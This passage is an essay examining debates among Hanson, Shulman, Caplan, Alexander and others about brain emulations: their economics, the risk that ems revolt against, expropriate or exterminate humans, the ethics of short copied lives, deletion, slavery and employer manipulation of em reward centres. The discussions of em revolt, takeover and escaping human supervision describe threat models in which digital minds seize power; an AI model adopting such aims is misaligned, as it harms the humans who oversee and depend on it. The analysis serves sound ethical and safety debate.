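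Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* in October 2011 that nations share values much less closely than teams and firms do, and that he saw no reason for ems to coordinate on the scale of a whole civilization. Copies who adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, so a clan that keeps going back to one saved mind loses much of its innovation. Breeding for perfect loyalty might also reduce mental agility. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the benefits more easily. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay. This would favour ems who accept such terms peacefully, but doing so requires much less of them than devotion to a superorganism.

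A copy would at least remember agreeing to the contract, which nobody born into poverty can do. But borrowers who remember signing sometimes still default, so someone has to enforce the contract. Hanson's point about innovation applies well to programmers, whose skills have to keep changing. It matters less for police and soldiers, the ems a singleton depends on.

By 2016 Hanson had taken up much of the same economics. In *The Age of Em*, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies made at the start of a workday who retire or end by its close, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Hanson expected ems to think of a spur's ending as something they chose not to remember. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, called this a "huge potential source of conflict", but granted that copies with only enough computing time for their task would have little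 chance to plan a rebellion.

### Would humans keep their wealth?

Ems in Hanson's book worry a great deal about mind theft, since a thief who copies an em can enslave or torture the copy. He expected surveillance, secure operating systems and tiny identity tags to protect property better than the law does now. He was less sure about war, which the poverty of ems makes more likely and their greater age makes less likely. Big cities should mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

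Hanson hoped humans might be like today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". Besides the usual argument that everyone relies on secure property, he pointed out that retired ems would be vulnerable in the same way as humans. This protection depends on how much ems themselves hope to retire. Where employers end most copies and have dropped the retirement guarantee, few workers would have much reason to defend the rule.

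The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, objected on Econlib (2016) that ems live through millennia in a human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40 per cent. That figure requires about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18 per cent. Caplan's calculation also treats each generation as adding a separate risk. But ems who keep returning to a saved state would not grow apart from humans in the way he feared, and weapons take time to build however fast their builders think.

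Caplan did not expect this to happen, because he thought employers would copy humble, docile people. In a second post on Econlib (2016), he wrote that docile ems would leave humans in charge, but that ems with ordinary human psychology would probably do terrible things to humans. Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he could find no reason to think all ems would be docile slaves.

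Hanson did not claim that humans would be safe. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He and Caplan debated in October 2016, and according to Caplan's account on Econlib (2016), Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent. Even as an upper limit, that is far higher than his 2008 reply would lead a reader to expect.

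## Would short, poor lives be good for the emulations that live them?

The title of Hanson's reply, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", describes what people in poor societies have put up with. That doesn't settle whether anyone should create such lives, because people can accept death calmly after a miserable life, or love their lives and dread losing them. Commenting on "Emulations Go Foom", Yudkowsky had complained that an economist should at least mention when a business plan involves torture and murder. Hanson answered that he "wasn't trying to make any ethical claims", though he saw nothing obviously unethical in testing cheaper emulation methods on an em who volunteered.

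The ethics came up anyway, in the last comments under his reply to Shulman.

### A deal with people who do not exist

Shulman thought Hanson's position conflicted with "Morality Is Overrated", Hanson's post from that March. By Shulman's account, Hanson argued there that morality requires large sacrifices for animals, future generations and other groups with little power, while deals based on people's actual preferences would favour those who already exist and have power. Shulman expected that largely selfish humans would make such a deal to avoid Hanson's scenario if they could.

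Hanson replied by appealing to possible people, who will exist only if somebody creates them. If they could join the deal, he wrote, "they'd prefer a chance at a short life over no life at all". He said ems who disliked short lives could make only copies they were sure would live long and safely. He added that a free labour market without externalities (costs or benefits to people outside a transaction) should be Pareto optimal, so no deal could make everyone better off. Shulman objected that possible people cannot take part in present deals. Hanson answered that no ems exist today, and that anyone who can save some capital now would gain enormously from letting em numbers grow without restraint.

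Shulman had found an inconsistency. If only living people's wishes count, possible ems have no say, but if possible ems have a say, so do the future generations whom Hanson's earlier post had left out. In his last comment, Hanson avoids the problem by relying on living savers alone, but then those savers have to want the deal. In Hanson and Hughes, Hughes told Hanson he thought most people would work hard to ban uploading if they expected it to lead to this future. Caplan made a similar complaint on Econlib (2015) about "dealism", Hanson's preference for deals over morality. He wrote that the deals Hanson proposed consistently failed the market test.

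Giving possible people a say would not by itself favour short lives either. Suppose a machine can run one em at a time for 100 days. It can give one em all 100 days, or 100 ems a day each. A possible em who doesn't know which of the 100 she would be gets either a 1 per cent chance of 100 days or one day for certain, so her expected time alive is the same. Short lives would give her more expected time only if they were more productive and so paid for more machines, as Hanson's economics implies.

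### Would the free market be Pareto optimal?

Economists can prove that a competitive market is Pareto optimal, but only under strong assumptions, including that owners keep their property until they choose to sell it. Shulman argued that owners would not keep theirs, so Hanson could not use the theorem against him without first showing that property would be safe.

The risk of revolt is also an externality. Suppose 1,000 firms each own capital worth 1 billion, and one of them creates a million extra ems, which adds one in ten thousand to the chance of a revolt that would destroy everything. The expected loss is 100 million, but the firm bears only 100,000 of it, so it will create the ems for any expected profit above 100,000. The same reasoning applies to a government that rushes ahead and raises the risk of a takeover or a war. A tax on em creation could make firms pay for the danger, but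 it would itself restrain em growth.

Eviction by itself is not an externality in this sense. When the Bobs bid up the rent, their landlord gains what the Alices lose, and standard theory treats this as the market working normally. A market outcome can therefore be Pareto optimal and still be terrible for some people. Caplan made this point in a debate with Hanson by imagining a slave trader, a cannibal and 10,000 orphans. By Hanson's standard of efficiency, Caplan said, the best outcome is for the cannibal to get the orphans and eat them. According to Caplan, Hanson accepted this and objected mainly that the example was not very relevant.

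Another difficulty is that the usual definition of Pareto optimality compares outcomes for a fixed set of people, but here the policy determines who will exist. Suppose a government can restrict copying or leave it unrestricted. In the table, a life worth zero is neither good nor bad for the em who lives it, and the million ems who exist under restriction would also exist if copying were unrestricted.

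| | Restricted copying | Free copying |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ems | 1 million | 100 million |
| Value of each em's life | 50 | 1 |
| Total value of em lives | 50 million | 100 million |
| Income of each human owner | 100 | 200 |

If never existing counts as zero welfare, free and restricted copying are both Pareto optimal, because restricting copying makes 99 million possible ems worse off and free copying makes each of the first million worse off. Pareto optimality therefore can't be used to choose between them. If never existing is not worse for anyone, restricting copying makes only the owners worse off. Free copying is then not Pareto optimal if the million better-paid ems could compensate the owners and still be better off.

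Hanson's comment about savers therefore matters more than his appeal to possible people. But it leaves out anyone who lives on wages without savings. In 1994 he suggested taxing uploads to help humans who lost out, and he pointed out to Hughes that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately. Even savers gain only if they survive to spend the money, and if the risk of extermination were anywhere near the 30 per cent that Hanson later allowed, a selfish saver might well refuse any amount of money.

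### Do more lives make a better world?

Hanson had explained his moral view to Hughes in 2006. He thought it was good to create beings whose lives were worth living, just as he was glad that others had created him. A policy that greatly raised uploads' wages would prevent vast numbers of them from existing, and he considered this a reason against it, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes asked whether this led to what philosophers call the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In the table, free copying has the higher total value, 100 million compared with 50 million. Hanson said the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him, but he did not think anyone should be very confident about such questions.

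Hughes held that only existing people have rights. He thought people should make future beings as happy as possible but have no duty to create them. He proposed laws that would cap the working week at 50 hours and reserve at least 30 per cent of each upload's processing time for its own enrichment. He compared them to laws that send children to school instead of work, which make children less profitable to have. Hanson answered that an employer could secretly run 10,000 willing copies of himself at a small fraction of the legal wage. Preventing this might require inspecting every computer able to run an upload, and no country could be allowed to opt out. Hughes and Hanson agreed that enforcement would take global governance, so the laws Hughes wanted would need something close to Shulman's singleton.

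When lives are barely worth living, a small error in valuing each one can also turn the total from a gain into a loss. If each of the 100 million lives is worth −1 instead of 1, free copying produces a loss of 100 million. Hanson argues that em lives would be good, partly because ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and partly because somebody like the lawyer judged each copy's life worth living before agreeing to it.

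That safeguard is weaker than it looks. In *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that some egoists would not identify with their copies and would let anyone copy them with almost no guarantees. Such people would make very cheap templates, and their consent would show only that they did not care what happened to their copies. Lenders would still want copies willing to work, which should rule out the most wretched lives, but people often keep working through lives they hate because they are afraid to die.

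### Is deleting a copy a death?

An eviction may matter less if the em has copies who live on. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental connections. Shulman used this idea in his 2010 paper to explain why some ems might accept deletion. For an em who held this view, being replaced by a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking.

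Philosophers disagree even about a simpler case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Shulman reported that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. When PhilPapers repeated the question in 2020, about 40 per cent chose death and about 35 per cent chose survival. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, which 54 per cent considered death and 28 per cent survival.

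Someone who thinks the traveller survives can still think that a deleted em dies, because all the traveller's memories arrive, whereas nobody inherits the memories the em has formed since her last backup. Shulman noted this limit of the survey, which was about a person's descendants and not about copies who share an ancestor. On a view like Parfit's, the loss grows with the time since the copies separated. An em with 30 years of memories who works for one day and is then deleted loses about 1/11,000 of her memories, while one who works for ten years after copying loses a quarter of them. If Google evicts all the millions of Alices and keeps no saved copy, none of them continues in anyone.

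Hanson expected most ems to be relaxed about being deleted. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, explained that an em with a thousand living copies might think of going to sleep and never waking as handing over to another version of herself. Alexander added that it hardly matters whether she is right, because the ems who think this way are the ones who will volunteer for short jobs. Competition would fill the world with ems who believed deletion was harmless whether or not it was, so their agreement is poor evidence that it is.

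One of Alexander's examples shows how hard such lives are to judge. An em takes a holiday every day, and each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood. But for each day the em spends on holiday, a thousand copies spend a day at work. Each copy would call her life wonderful, and she might be right if she also enjoyed the work. If she did not, her happy memories would mislead her about how the ems were spending their time.

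### Slavery and altered minds

Caplan doubted that ems would have much choice. In a 2016 reply to Hanson, he predicted that a "large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He argued that most humans would not regard ems as human, and that humans would at first control which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to. In his view, employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that they cannot tell how much the workers can do. He argued that employers of ems could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death and seeing what they achieved. The employers could then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did less.

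According to Alexander, Hanson expected little slavery in the em world because the rule of law would be strong, slaves produce less than free workers, and owners gain little from enslaving someone who already works for subsistence. One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, raised a more specific objection to the slavery scenario. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would work for nearly three years between a human owner's daily inspections. Other ems would have to supervise them, and McCluskey thought those supervisors would sympathize with their fellow ems. This makes permanent control by humans unlikely, but ems could still enslave other ems, as humans have enslaved other humans.

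Caplan was not troubled by his prediction because he thinks ems would not be conscious and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. If he is right, Hanson's case for creating them also fails, since lives that nobody experiences add nothing to total welfare. If ems are conscious, the outcome Caplan predicted would be among the worst things anyone could build.

Alexander worried about ems who would be content. He granted that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day because employers selected them for it. But the citizens of *Brave New World* are happy too, and he wanted to defend his own values even if they were "provincial and arbitrary". Hanson had anticipated this reaction and asked readers who felt like disowning such descendants to first study what ems enjoy and take pride in, and what they would criticize about our era.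 In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he told anyone who still objected afterwards, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

Asking ems whether their lives are good is useful only if their employers haven't manipulated the answers. Alexander pointed out that employers could give ems the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or take control of the reward centres in their brains, which he considered worse than slavery. When an em who has always loved work says so, that is evidence about her life, but her praise for the job is little evidence if her employer can switch the feeling on. Hanson's book discussed adjustments to em minds, including ones that suppress sexual desire, but Alexander noticed that it never mentioned controlling reward directly.

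### Would a good life excuse the harm?

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, use an invented case to examine the ethics of making an emulation. A company builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and trains her to be safe and useful. In the process, it deceives her, causes her pain, rewrites her beliefs, and creates and deletes many versions of her. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs the company plausibly commits, including wrongful creation and wrongful destruction. They object that the company makes Emma for its own purposes, knowing in advance how it will harm her, though they do not claim that all parents wrong the children they create. The company also cannot plead self-defence when it deletes a version that might be dangerous, they argue, because it chose to create the danger.

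The company could reply, much as Hanson did for possible people, that Emma's life is good on the whole and that the realistic alternative was not creating her at all. Bradley and Saad give three answers. Competition would make companies unlikely to compensate emulations with good lives, just as most shoppers buy cheap meat instead of paying for animals to have a happy life first. A benefit also does not cancel a wrong, so someone who helped a colleague get a pay rise may not then steal $1,000 from her. And a happy life for a later Emma does not benefit the versions the company has already deleted.

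The first answer fits Hanson's scenario well, since he expected competition to eliminate costly guarantees such as retirement. The third counts against adding up em lives as if one em's happiness could make up for another's suffering. The comparison with theft is less decisive, because Emma never agreed to anything, whereas Hanson's lawyer knows what a copy's life will be like and the copy remembers agreeing to it. The copy's consent makes a large moral difference as long as she stands by it.

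An em who agrees to be deleted at the end of the day may change her mind before then. Few legal systems would let a human sign a binding contract to die, and an em who begs to go on living has the same reason to want release from one as a human would. Hanson's slow-speed retirement would let her employer reclaim nearly all the hardware without killing her. An employer who deletes her anyway, to save the small cost of keeping her, does her a serious wrong even if she was glad to exist that morning.
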